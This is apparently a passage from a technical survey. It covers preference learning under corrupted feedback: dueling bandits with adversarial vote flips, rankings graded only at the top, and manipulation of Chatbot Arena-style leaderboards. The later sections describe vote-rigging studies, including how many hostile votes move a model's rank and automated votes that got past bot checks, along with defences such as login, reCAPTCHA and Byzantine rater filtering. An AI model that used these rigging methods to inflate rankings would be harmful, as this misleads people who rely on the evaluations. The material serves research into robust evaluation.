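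The factor $1/\kappa$ can be very large. With the logistic function, it is about 10 if scores lie between −1 and 1 and about 400 if they lie between −3 and 3. A second algorithm, RCDB-S, removes $1/\kappa$ from the $\sqrt T$ term by estimating the slope separately for each pair. This helps because two good responses have similar scores, and the logistic function is steep when scores are similar. The corruption term still contains $1/\kappa$, since the adversary can flip answers only on pairs with very different scores, where the slope is small.

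Di and colleagues tested RCDB on simulated votes with five features and 32 possible responses. In 2,000 rounds, the adversary could flip 45 votes, using one of four strategies:

- flip the first 45 votes;
- flip votes at random;
- flip only votes that agree with the true preference;
- make one weak response win whenever it appears.

RCDB had lower regret than three earlier algorithms under all four attacks. MaxPairUCB chooses pairs by the same rule as RCDB but has no weights, so the weights probably explain most of the difference between the two. When the number of flips at the start rose from 20 to 200, RCDB's regret grew roughly linearly, as the theory predicts. The researchers tuned the other algorithms for each attack, but RCDB had the advantage of being given $C$.

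### When nobody knows C

The operator of a real service doesn't know how many false votes it will receive. Di and colleagues suggest choosing a tolerance $\bar C$ and running RCDB as if $C=\bar C$. The guarantee then holds with $\bar C$ in place of $C$, provided there are no more than $\bar C$ flips. Beyond that number, the guarantee no longer applies, and regret may grow in proportion to $T$.

A tolerance of about $\sqrt T$ flips adds little to the regret bound, because the corruption term is then no larger than the other term. Over one million rounds, this is about 1,000 flips. Di and colleagues cite a proof that if the adversary sees the pair before acting, no method can tolerate many more flips than this and still have near-optimal regret when all votes are honest.

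The two-learner method avoids this trade-off only because its adversary must act before the draw. If an item has a 1% chance of appearing, the learner multiplies its loss by 100 when it does appear. An adversary who acts in advance must alter about 100 results for one to reach the learner, but an adversary who sees the pair first gets the same effect by flipping a single result. A service that lets voters read both answers before voting should therefore be careful about relying on the $2C$ guarantee, since some voters may be dishonest.

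### How much corruption the guarantees can take

The table compares the guarantees for one million rounds. The first two columns use the ten models introduced at the beginning, and the third uses five features with scores between −1 and 1. Only the two-learner figures include all constants and logarithms. The figures for Agarwal and colleagues leave out constants, and the RCDB figures leave out constants and logarithms.

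| Budget $C$ | Two learners | Agarwal and colleagues | RCDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,100 | 416,000 | 48,000 |
| 100 | 6,300 | 516,000 | 52,000 |
| 1,000 | 8,100 | 1.4 million | 95,000 |
| 100,000 | 113,000 | 100 million | 4.8 million |
| Largest possible regret | 100,000 | 100,000 | 4 million |

Altering 100 results barely changes the two learners' regret bound, and altering 1,000 raises it by a third. Choosing pairs at random has an expected regret of 90,000, so the bound stops being useful at a budget of about 77,000 altered results.

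A better proof would not remove this limit. With a budget of about 100,000, an adversary can hide which model is best. Altering one in ten of the best model's results against a single rival makes the two equal in direct contests. The budget doesn't count the rival's results against the other eight models, so the adversary can also make the rival win 60% of those. The two models then look identical. Any method can only guess which is best, and its regret is 50,000 or more in at least one of the two possible cases.

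The guarantee of Agarwal and colleagues is too large to be useful in a run of this length, even without corruption. RCDB's rough figure reaches the largest possible regret at about 83,000 flips, but this is too optimistic, because with the constants and logarithms from the proof the bound is already 5.3 million at 100 flips. RCDB's formula still shows that flips become the larger of the two sources of regret once there are more than $\sqrt T$, or 1,000, of them.

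A fixed number of false votes matters less as honest votes accumulate. But if 5% of all votes are false, $C$ grows with $T$, and so does the corruption term.

### Raters who get better with practice

Some errors come from inexperience. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, study raters whose errors shrink as they learn what they like. A rater in their model chooses $a$ over $a'$ with probability

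$$\sigma\left(\mu(a)-\mu(a')+c_t\right),\qquad |c_t|\le c\,t^{\rho-1},$$

where $\mu$ is the true score, $c_t$ is the rater's error in round $t$ and $c$ is a constant. The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, says how slowly the errors shrink. The total error over $T$ rounds is of order $T^\rho$, which takes the place of the corruption budget.

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.5 and a rater should prefer A to B with probability 0.60. If the first error is a full point in B's favour, the probability starts at 0.36. It is at least 0.57 by round 100 and almost exactly 0.60 by round 10,000.

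For such raters, Cheng and colleagues prove that regret must be at least of order $d\max(\sqrt T,T^\rho)$ in the worst case, even if the learner knows $\rho$. This is the same rate as for arbitrary corruption of the same total size. The $T^\rho$ term arises because errors of about $T^{\rho-1}$ can hide differences in quality of that size, and missing one in every round adds up to a regret of about $T^\rho$.

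The rater's errors in this proof never need to shrink. The model sets only an upper limit on each error, so it allows a rater whose errors are small from the start and stay that way. The result therefore shows that a limit on the errors is not enough to make learning easier, but it doesn't show that practice is useless.

Cheng and colleagues also give an algorithm, RoSMID, that matches this rate up to logarithms. It assumes that responses can vary continuously and that the score has a single peak. In each round it shows its current response beside a variation in a random direction, then uses the vote to adjust the current response. Its step size is

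$$\eta=\frac{\sqrt{\ln T}}{d\,T^{\max(1/2,\rho)}},$$

so each vote has less influence when errors shrink slowly. Over one million rounds, the steps are 32 times smaller for $\rho=0.75$ than for $\rho=0.5$.

The analysis splits the regret into two parts:

$$R_T\le\left[\frac{c_0\ln T}{\eta}+8d^2\eta T+c_1\right]+2\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}b_t^\top(a_t-\tilde a).$$

The bracket is the usual loss from learning, with constants $c_0$ and $c_1$. In the sum, $b_t$ is how much the rater's error distorts the step, $a_t$ is the current response, and $\tilde a$ is very nearly the best response. An error therefore matters less when the current response is close to the best.

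This is circular, because the distance from the best response depends on the regret being bounded. Cheng and colleagues start with a crude bound on the regret, use it to bound the distance, derive a better bound on the regret, and repeat. For $\rho=0.75$, the exponent of $T$ in the bound falls from 1.5 to 1.125, then to 0.94 and 0.84, and approaches 0.75.

The designer needs to know $\rho$ to set this step size. Without it, the designer has to decide in advance how much error to prepare for, and the errors may then follow any pattern. With steps proportional to $T^{-1/2}$, regret per round falls to zero if the total error grows more slowly than $T^{0.75}$. Steps proportional to $T^{-0.9}$ raise that limit to $T^{0.95}$, but then regret can be of order $T^{0.9}$ even when raters make no errors. Over one million rounds without errors, that is a regret of about 250,000, compared with 1,000 for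 steps proportional to $T^{-1/2}$, leaving out constants.

In simulations with five dimensions and 100,000 rounds, RoSMID's regret grew more slowly than $T^\rho$ for every tested $\rho$ in $[0.5, 1)$. Cheng and colleagues estimated these growth rates from the last 1% of rounds, averaged over five runs, so the estimates are rough. When the algorithms were not given $\rho$, RoSMID did best, and Sparring did about as well despite having no guarantee in this setting.

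None of the simulations tests whether real raters improve in this way. Cheng and colleagues base the assumption on behavioural studies of people who use a system repeatedly. It suits an assistant that learns one person's taste over many conversations. It fits a public leaderboard less well, because new visitors keep arriving and the average error may not fall. It also doesn't account for paid annotators who become careless as they tire.

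## Ranking a list each round and seeing grades only for its top

A help page may list several responses to a common question. The order of the whole list matters to visitors, but few will grade every response. *Online Learning to Rank with Top-k Feedback* (Chaudhuri and Tewari, 2016) describes a similar case, an app that ranks activities for reducing stress but asks each user to rate only the top one or two, because rating them all would be tiring and would reveal more than many users want to share.

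In their model, the learner ranks the same $m$ items in every round. An adversary has fixed in advance which items each user finds useful, and these grades can change arbitrarily from one user to the next. The learner sees the grades of its top $k$ items only. If $L(\sigma,g)$ is the loss of ranking $\sigma$ when the grades are $g$, the regret is

$$R_T=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}L(\sigma_t,g_t)\right]-\min_{\sigma}\sum_{t=1}^{T}L(\sigma,g_t).$$

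The benchmark is the best single ranking in hindsight. The model uses every grade without adjusting for the rater's strictness, so it cannot distinguish a strict rater from one who finds fewer items useful.

### Three ways to score a list

Suppose the page lists responses A, B, C and D in that order, and a visitor finds only B and D useful.

- Pairwise loss counts the pairs in which a useless response is above a useful one. Here it is 3, because A is above B and D, and C is above D.
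- Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) gives a useful response in position $p$ a credit of $1/\log_2(1+p)$. B earns 0.63 and D earns 0.43, for a total of 1.06. The best order would earn 1.63.
- Precision at $n$ counts the useful responses among the top $n$, in any order. Precision at 2 is 1 here.

The sum of the positions of the useful responses, here 2 + 4 = 6, is a simpler measure than pairwise loss. It gives the same regret because the two differ by an amount that depends only on how many responses are useful.

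Now suppose the visitor grades only the top two, marking A useless and B useful. Four possibilities remain for C and D.

| C useful? | D useful? | Pairwise loss | DCG | Precision at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 1.13 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 3 | 1.06 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 3 | 1.56 | 1 |

The learner can't identify the true row, so unlike a learner in an ordinary bandit problem, it can't determine its own pairwise loss or DCG.

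### Learning without seeing the loss

Partial monitoring is the theory of such problems. The learner knows which loss and feedback each combination of choice and outcome would produce, but it sees only the feedback. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, illustrate this with a spam filter that gets no feedback on its guesses. The filter can also answer "don't know", which incurs a loss of $c$ and reveals the correct label, while a wrong guess incurs a loss of 1.

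If $c$ is 0.6, every "don't know" answer has an expected loss at least 0.1 higher than the better guess, which is wrong at most half the time, so regret grows as $T^{2/3}$. If $c$ is 0.4, "don't know" is the best choice whenever between 40% and 60% of messages are spam. The filter can then learn without adding regret when learning matters most, and regret grows only as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms.

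For lists, the choices to compare are neighbouring rankings, which differ only in the order of two adjacent items. A learner that can find the better of any two neighbours can sort the whole list. The important question is whether it can find the better one while showing only those two rankings.

Suppose visitors find A and B useful 90% of the time, and C and D about half the time. If the learner sees only the top two grades each round, the rankings ABCD and ABDC both give it the grades of A and B, so no number of rounds with these rankings can show whether C or D should come third. To see C's grade, the learner has to move C above A or B, which adds at least 0.4 to the expected pairwise loss. The added loss is the same even if C and D differ by only 0.01, and this leads to the $T^{2/3}$ rate, much as in duels with Borda regret.

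With three grades per round, ABCD reveals C's grade and ABDC reveals D's. Using the sum of positions as the loss,

$$L(\text{ABCD},g)-L(\text{ABDC},g)=g(D)-g(C).$$

The learner can therefore alternate at random between the two rankings and compare the average grades of C and D. This comparison is enough, even though the learner never observes its full loss when D is last. The only downside is that it sometimes shows the slightly worse of two neighbours.

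In general, neighbours $a$ and $b$ are locally observable if some function $v$ satisfies

$$\sum_{c} v\big(c,F(c,g)\big)=L(a,g)-L(b,g)\quad\text{for all grades } g,$$

where $F(c,g)$ is the feedback from ranking $c$. The sum may include only $a$, $b$ and any rankings that are also best whenever $a$ and $b$ are both best. If it needs other rankings, the pair is only globally observable.

When there is something to learn, worst-case regret grows as $\sqrt T$ if all neighbours are locally observable. It grows as $T^{2/3}$ if all are globally observable but some are not locally observable, and in proportion to $T$ if some are not globally observable. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed this classification by including games in which several choices always have the same loss. Precision at $n$ gives such a game, because reordering the top $n$ items does not change the loss.

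### Where the rate changes

Chaudhuri and Tewari had determined the minimax regret rates for pairwise loss and DCG when the learner sees one grade per round. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (Zhang and Tewari, 2023) gives the rates for every $k$, the number of top-ranked items whose grades the learner sees.

| Measure | Top 1 to $m-2$ graded | Top $m-1$ or all $m$ graded |
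|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| DCG | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| Precision at $n$ | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |

All three measures are globally observable, because the learner can put any item first and see its grade. For pairwise loss and DCG, two neighbouring rankings that swap the items at positions $p$ and $p+1$ together reveal both items' grades if $p$ is at most $k$. The last swap is at positions $m-1$ and $m$, so the learner needs to see $m-1$ grades to cover every swap. The rate therefore improves when the learner sees three grades instead of two on a list of four, or 99 instead of 98 on a list of 100.

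Precision at $n$ avoids this problem. Suppose C has one of the top two places and the learner must choose between A and B for the other. It can show A first and C second, or B first and C second. One grade per round is enough, and moving A or B from second place to first does not change the list's precision at 2.

The rates describe the worst case and don't account for how much each mistake matters. In a list of 100, swapping a useful response with an adjacent useless one changes DCG by 0.37 at the very top but only 0.0003 at the very bottom. Pairwise loss counts both mistakes equally. The 99th grade therefore matters less to a service that uses DCG than the table suggests.

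Dividing a measure by its best possible value for each user can make learning impossible. Normalised DCG uses this division so that a user who finds one response useful counts as much as a user who finds ten. Suppose half the users find only A useful and the other half find only B and C useful. In another population, half find only B useful and the other half find only A and C useful. A learner that gets one grade per round can't tell these populations apart, because each response is useful to half the users in both. But the best ranking starts with A in the first population and B in the second, so any learner loses at least about 0.036 per round in at least one of them.

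Chaudhuri and Tewari prove that regret grows in proportion to $T$ for normalised DCG and for the normalised versions of the other two measures when $k=1$. Two grades per round would separate the populations in this example, but Chaudhuri and Tewari leave the general case open, and Zhang and Tewari's results don't cover it.

Learning is easier when users' grades come from a fixed distribution. Tsuchiya, Ito and Honda (2022), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Partial Monitoring*, prove that in any globally observable game, one algorithm can have regret of order $(\ln T)^2/\Delta^2$ when outcomes come from a fixed distribution and about $T^{2/3}$ when they are arbitrary. They also give bounds for corrupted outcomes. However, a general method that considers each ranking separately is impractical for long lists, because even 20 items have $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible rankings.

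### Two algorithms

Chaudhuri and Tewari avoid listing the rankings by estimating one total per item. Their algorithm divides the run into $K$ equal blocks:

1. In each block, pick $\lceil m/k\rceil$ rounds at random for exploration. In each of these, put a different group of $k$ items at the top, so that every item gets one grade.
2. In all other rounds, add random noise to each item's total grade from earlier blocks and sort the items by the result. The noise keeps the ranking from being too predictable.
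3. At the end of the block, add the new grades to the totals.

With four responses and grades for only the top two, one exploration round puts A and B at the top and another puts C and D there. Because the exploration rounds are chosen at random, their grades give an unbiased estimate of the block's averages, even if preferences change within the block.

If $C_1$ is the largest possible loss in a round, and the sorting method would have regret of at most $C_2\sqrt T$ if it saw all the grades, the total regret is at most

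$$C_1\left\lceil\frac{m}{k}\right\rceil K+\frac{C_2T}{\sqrt K}.$$

Using more blocks means more exploration but fresher information. The best choice of $K$ gives regret of order $\lceil m/k\rceil^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, so seeing eight times as many grades per round roughly halves the regret.

Chaudhuri and Tewari tested this with 20 items over 10,000 rounds, measuring regret in DCG. With 200 blocks, regret fell as the number of grades seen per round rose from one to five and then ten, partly because exploration took up 40% of rounds with one grade but only 4% with ten. With 400 blocks and one grade, exploration took up 80% of rounds, and regret was much higher. The simulated users nearly all liked the same five items, so the test provides little evidence about changing preferences.

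For precision at $n$, Zhang and Tewari reach the $\sqrt T$ rate by adapting Lattimore and Szepesvári's NeighborhoodWatch2. The algorithm estimates the difference in loss between each choice and its neighbours, then combines these comparisons into one set of probabilities. With one grade per round, all that matters in a ranking is which $n$ items are at the top and which of them comes first. For precision at 3 on a list of 20, this leaves 3,420 choices.

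The better rate doesn't make this algorithm better for a real service. Leaving out constants, its regret bound in this example exceeds the largest possible regret until about four billion rounds. The block algorithm's bound is about 220,000 after one million rounds, out of a possible three million, and it stays below this algorithm's bound for more than $10^{23}$ rounds.

Both algorithms rank a fixed list, whereas a chatbot writes new responses to every prompt. Chaudhuri and Tewari also give a version that scores items by their features, as a reward model does, and replaces the ranking measure with a smoother loss that is easier to minimise. For two such losses, this version has regret of order $T^{2/3}$ with one grade per round. For a third, which compares items in pairs, it has regret of the same order with two grades per round. On search data from Yahoo, two of the three versions performed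 very close to a method that received every grade.

### When more feedback arrives

The $T^{2/3}$ rate no longer applies if users reveal everything they found useful. *Online Ranking* (Ailon, 2013) studies a learner that ranks $n$ items and then sees which ones the user chose. Here $k$ is the maximum number of items a user can choose, from anywhere on the list, and the loss is the sum of the chosen items' positions. The learner keeps a score for each item, raises it by a fixed amount $\eta$ whenever a user chooses the item, and draws its next ranking from the Plackett-Luce model with these scores.

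In this model, the chance that one item ranks above another follows Bradley-Terry, so the algorithm is in effect learning the order of every pair separately. Each pair adds at most $\ln 2/\eta$ to the regret for slow learning. If $M$ is the largest number of pairs that can be in the wrong order in one round, the whole regret is at most

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln 2}{\eta}+\frac{\eta TM}{2}.$$

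Since $M$ is at most $nk$, the best $\eta$ gives regret of order $n^{3/2}\sqrt{Tk}$. Ailon proves a lower bound that matches this up to a constant factor. With 20 items and one choice per user, the regret over one million rounds is at most about 74,000.

The same method works when each user supplies a whole ranking and the learner's score is the Spearman correlation between the user's ranking and the learner's. Ailon uses an unnormalised version, which multiplies each item's positions in the two rankings and sums the products. Regret is of order $n^3\sqrt T$. The power of $n$ is larger because of the scale of the score, which for 20 items can vary by 1,330 in a single round. Over one million rounds, the bound is about 1.9 per round, a smaller share of the possible loss than with single choices.

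An algorithm can learn to rank from one number per round if that number is the total loss of the list it showed. *Bandit Online Optimization Over the Permutahedron* (Ailon, Hatano and Takimoto, 2013) gives such an algorithm, with regret of order $n^{3/2}\sqrt T$ if losses are at most 1. A visitor's overall rating of the list could supply this number, provided it measured the loss. For pairwise loss, such a rating would give a better rate than 18 separate grades on a list of 20.

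### How many responses to have graded

One grade per round already allows the best rate if only the choice of the top few responses matters. A designer who cares about the whole order should consider changing who grades instead of asking everyone for a few more grades.

The table applies the bounds for pairwise loss to 20 responses and one million rounds. The rows with one, five, ten and 18 grades use the block algorithm with Ailon's method for sorting.

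| Grading plan | Total grades | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in every round | 1 million | 7.6 million |
| Top 5 in every round | 5 million | 4.5 million |
| Top 10 in every round | 10 million | 3.5 million |
| Top 18 in every round | 18 million | 3.5 million |
| All 20 in every round | 20 million | 170,000 |
| All 20 in a random 5% of rounds | 1 million | 740,000 |

The last plan uses as many grades as the first, but its bound is about ten times lower. The bound follows from Ailon's result if the learner updates its scores only after the fully graded rounds. Regret over those rounds is at most of order $\sqrt{0.05\,T}$, and because they are a random sample, multiplying by 20 gives a bound for the whole run. Since these rounds grade every response in the list, the learner never has to move a response it is unsure about to the top to find out how good it is.

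This plan suits paid annotators better than visitors. Visitors who agree to grade 20 responses may have different tastes from those who refuse, and the sample is then no longer random. A careless rater also does more damage by supplying 20 bad grades instead of one.

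## Careless and hostile votes in collected comparisons

Suppose honest raters prefer model A to model B 55% of the time, and one vote in ten comes from someone who clicks at random. A's expected share falls to 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 54.5%. Its lead over an even split shrinks from 5 percentage points to 4.5, so confirming that lead takes about 1.23 times as many votes. By the pollsters' rule, the number needed rises from 384 to 474.

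If the same tenth of votes always go to B instead, A's share falls to 0.9 × 0.55, or 49.5%, and B takes the lead. Collecting more votes then makes the wrong answer look more certain, because hostile votes remain a tenth of the total. More votes would dilute them if their number were fixed.

In general, a share $q$ of random votes multiplies every gap by $1-q$ and the number of votes needed by $1/(1-q)^2$. A share $q$ of hostile votes reverses a gap of $\Delta$ once

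$$q>\frac{2\Delta}{1+2\Delta}.$$

| Honest votes for A | Lead on Arena's scale | Hostile share that produces a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 points | 2.0% |
| 55% | 35 points | 9.1% |
| 60% | 70 points | 16.7% |
| 75% | 191 points | 33.3% |

Careless votes can be biased rather than random. A rater who always clicks on the left does no more harm than a random one if the site shuffles the positions. But a rater who always picks the longer answer without reading it helps whichever model writes more, and if that is B, the effect resembles hostile voting. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent answers in two sets of human feedback leaned in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings shifted by more than 13 points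 on a 100-point scale. Some verdicts may have changed because fewer annotators remained, but such a large shift in the mean is hard to explain by random clicking.

### How far bad votes moved Arena's models

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*) simulated both kinds of bad vote using 55,000 public Chatbot Arena votes covering 64 models. They treated the existing votes as honest, replaced some with bad ones and ranked the models again. Careless votes were random, while hostile votes went to the model the attacker wanted to promote. The table shows the ranks of three models when bad votes made up 1%, 5% and 10% of the total.

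| Model | Original rank | With careless votes | With hostile votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21, 20, 21 | 23, 21, 17 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39, 41, 34 | 36, 32, 28 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38, 38, 41 | 34, 34, 29 |

The abstract speaks of moves of up to five places, but this is true only of careless votes. At 10%, hostile votes raised the three models by 4, 11 and 7 places. (Zhao and colleagues give the second gain as nine, which does not match the ranks in their table.)

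Careless votes had no consistent effect on rank. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places when 5% of the votes were careless and rose five when 10% were. Random clicks pull all win rates towards one half and favour no model, so much of this movement is probably chance. Moves of one or two places mean little, since Llama-2-7b-chat fell two places even though 1% of the votes were hostile votes in its favour.

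Hostile votes can change a model's score more than the same number of careless votes, because they all favor the same result. Suppose a model wins 40% of its battles against opponents that all have the same score. If hostile voters hand it the win in a tenth of its battles, its share rises to 46%, which raises its score by about 43 points on Arena's scale. If random clicks decide those battles instead, its share rises to 41% and its score by only about 7 points, and other weak models gain as well.

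Bad votes are hard to recognise afterwards, because honest raters also disagree. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A filter that removed raters for disagreeing with others would remove many honest ones.

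Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how each rater's votes rank the models, because people tend to agree more about models than about single answers. But this takes many votes. If honest raters side with the majority 60% of the time and careless ones 50%, telling them apart with a 5% error rate in each direction takes about 265 votes per rater. If honest raters sided with the majority 75% of the time, 38 votes would be enough, so questions with clearer answers make better checks.

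Automated voting was also hard to stop. In October 2024 the researchers got 100 automated votes past Arena's bot checks, all cast as ties to avoid favouring any model.

### How many hostile votes it takes, and the defences

Two papers presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 estimated how many hostile votes it takes to change a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking in an offline simulation of Arena. In one of its tests, a model in 129th place with 2,443 votes needed 126 hostile votes to rise one place, 415 to rise five and 1,246 to rise fifty. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of new ones could improve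 a model's rank.

Hundreds of votes are less than 0.1% of 1.7 million, far below the shares in the first table. But a model's score depends mainly on its own battles, and 1,246 votes is about half the number that the model in 129th place already had. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* showed that two votes can be enough to change the order where scores are close.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, added hostile votes to a set of just over 100,000. Hostile votes amounting to less than 2% of the total were enough to raise a model two or three places, and 10% raised some models by up to 20 places. The number of hostile votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so a leaderboard with 5 million votes should need about 50 times as many as one with 100,000. All three studies used recorded or simulated votes and did not try to change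 the live ranking.

Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users before it worked with Huang, Nasr and colleagues. Their work together led to further measures, including login and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. According to the researchers' analysis, the defences make manipulation substantially more expensive. Min and colleagues also tested several defences and concluded that Arena needs to keep improving them.

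Fleisig and colleagues propose looking for accounts whose votes always help the same model, since honest votes should have mixed effects. They also suggest verified accounts, equal weight for different groups of prompts and a limit on submitting many similar models at once. They tested scoring that gives less weight to battles won by low-ranked models. At full strength, a win by the tenth-ranked model counts a tenth as much as a win by the first. This reduced the largest gain from adding extra models to the leaderboard from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The new weights also change the ranking when nobody is cheating.

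### A random walk towards the winners

Some hostile votes will get past any login or bot check, so researchers have also looked for ranking methods that can withstand them. One line of work starts from Rank Centrality, which Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) designed for honest raters.

Items can be scored with a random walk. At each step, the walk picks another item at random and moves to it with a probability equal to the share of votes that item won against the current one. Otherwise it stays put. An item's score is the share of time a long walk spends on it, which is highest for items that beat many others, especially strong ones.

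When raters have not compared every pair, the walker moves only between items that they have compared. If $\hat P(j,i)$ is the share of votes that $j$ won against $i$, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of opponents that any item has, the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$ is

$$M(i,j)=\frac{\hat P(j,i)}{d_{\max}} .$$

Take three responses whose strengths are 4, 2 and 1, and enough honest votes to measure every share exactly.

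| | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From A** | 0.733 | 0.167 | 0.100 |
| **From B** | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| **From C** | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.267 |

The walker spends 4/7 of the time on A, 2/7 on B and 1/7 on C, so the scores are proportional to the strengths. This works because the walker moves from A to B as often as from B to A. It is on A twice as often as on B, but when on A it is half as likely to move to B as it is to move to A when on B. Under Bradley-Terry, the same balance holds for every pair.

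With real votes, the shares contain sampling error. Suppose each of $n$ items has about $d$ random opponents and each pair gets $k$ honest votes. Negahban and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the relative error of the scores is at most of order

$$b^{5/2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{kd}},$$

where $b$ is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest. Four times as many votes per item therefore halve the bound. In simulations with 400 items, the method was about as accurate as a maximum-likelihood fit.

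### Why a few colluding raters defeat it

The guarantee fails when some raters work together, because their errors do not average out. Suppose 10% of raters always vote for the weaker of two responses. With unlimited votes, the scores of A, B and C settle at 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20 instead of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. If 30% vote this way, the scores are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32, which barely distinguish the responses.

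*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) proves that, with any number of items, if hostile raters are a constant share of all raters and always vote for the weaker item, then for some sets of strengths the error stays above a fixed level however many votes arrive. That level is low, only about 0.04% when 10% of raters are hostile and strengths differ by a factor of two, so the theorem shows that the error need not vanish but gives little indication of its size. A maximum-likelihood fit has the same weakness as the random walk, because it also treats the distorted vote shares as accurate.

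### Filtering raters by their patterns of votes

Datar and colleagues add a filter that removes suspicious raters before the walk. Their hostile raters are "Byzantine", a computing term for participants who may behave in any way. These raters can collude, and they know the true strengths, the honest votes and the algorithm. The honest raters all follow the same Bradley-Terry model.

No single vote can show that a rater is hostile, since honest raters sometimes prefer the weaker item. The filter therefore requires each rater to compare one item with many opponents. If an item is as good as each of its 100 opponents, an honest rater should prefer it 50 times, give or take 5, so a rater who never prefers it stands out.

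A cleverer attacker could vote for the item over 50 opponents and against it for the other 50, which also gives a total of 50 wins. To catch this, the filter divides the opponents into two groups and subtracts the item's wins against one group from its wins against the other. The difference should be close to 0 for an honest rater, but it is 50 for the attacker when the groups match the pattern of the attack. That pattern isn't known in advance, so the filter tries every way of dividing the opponents.

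The whole method, called Byzantine Spectral Ranking, does the following for each item:

1. Pick $k$ raters at random and have each compare the item with all $d$ of its opponents.
2. For every division of the opponents into two groups, calculate each rater's difference and find the median among the raters.
3. Mark the raters whose difference is more than $5\sqrt{(d\ln k)/2}$ from the median.
4. If a division produces more marked raters than a set limit, remove their votes on this item.

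It then runs Rank Centrality on the remaining votes. The median is a safe reference point only if most of the chosen raters are honest. Some hostile raters may remain, but they either are too few to matter or vote so much like honest raters that they do little damage.

If the share of hostile raters is at most $(1-\epsilon)/2$ for some fixed $\epsilon$ above zero, and $k$ is at least $18d_{\max}/\epsilon^2$, the relative error is, with high probability, at most

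$$480\,b^{5/2}\max\left(\frac{d_{\max}}{k},\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{d_{\min}}}\right),$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest number of opponents that any item has. The error therefore goes to zero with enough opponents and raters, even if 49% of the raters are hostile.

This is consistent with the first table, where hostile votes making up 9.1% of the total were enough to cancel a 55% majority. The table uses only the totals for one pair, while the filter also uses who cast each vote. The filter needs many answers from the same person about the same item. A visitor who votes only once or twice provides almost no usable data, so the method suits paid annotators better than a public leaderboard.

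### What the filter costs

An item with 100 opponents has about $1.3\times10^{30}$ possible divisions, too many for any computer to check. A faster version splits the opponents into small groups and checks each group separately. With 1,024 items and 100 opponents each, ten groups of ten require 10,240 checks per item. The faster version's running time grows with the square of the number of items.

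The method also needs a lot of votes. If 30% of raters are hostile, $\epsilon$ is 0.4, and an item with 100 opponents needs 11,250 raters who each make 100 comparisons. If 40% are hostile, it needs 45,000 raters.

Even then, the guarantee has no practical value for ordinary numbers of items. For the faster version, the bound's slowest-shrinking term, $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/\ln n}$, falls only from 0.53 to 0.44 as the number of items $n$ grows from a thousand to a million. With the factor of 480 in front, the bound drops below 1 only when $n$ has more than a million digits.

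The margin in step 3 is also too wide. With 100 opponents and 1,000 raters, it is 93, so the attacker whose difference was 50 would pass. Datar and colleagues calculate that the faster version would need more than $10^{21}$ items before its filter could remove anyone. They used a narrower margin and a different limit on marked raters in their experiments, so the results support the idea of the filter but not the exact algorithm in the proof.

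In the main simulation, 100 simulated raters all compared the same randomly chosen pairs, about half of those possible among 200 items. The hostile raters followed one of four strategies. When about 30% of raters always voted for the weaker item, Rank Centrality's order had almost no correlation with the true one. The filtered method gave better orders than Rank Centrality under all four strategies. It did worst when all hostile raters voted according to the same random ranking, but its error was still about half that of Rank Centrality.

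Datar and colleagues also took real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people and added simulated hostile raters. The filtered method had lower errors than Rank Centrality for most hostile strategies and proportions of hostile raters. It ordered the sushi only slightly better, because five of the ten kinds were almost equally popular. The comparison favoured Rank Centrality, because the researchers had used it on the original votes to calculate the "true" scores.

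None of these strategies targeted the adjusted filter. The simulations do not test an attacker who knows the narrower margin and tries to stay just inside it.

### Why no method works beyond one half

Datar and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee an accurate ranking for all strengths once half the raters are hostile. Suppose half the raters prefer A to B 80% of the time and the other half prefer B to A 80% of the time. The first half could be honest and the second half imitating people with the opposite taste, or the reverse. Both cases produce the same votes, so an algorithm must give the same answer in both. That answer can't be close to the truth in both cases, so the algorithm fails at least half the time in one of them. If more than half the raters are hostile, the extra ones can vote honestly and the argument still works.

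The proof assumes that votes are the only evidence. A platform that knows from other evidence that some raters are trustworthy could use their votes to tell the two worlds apart.

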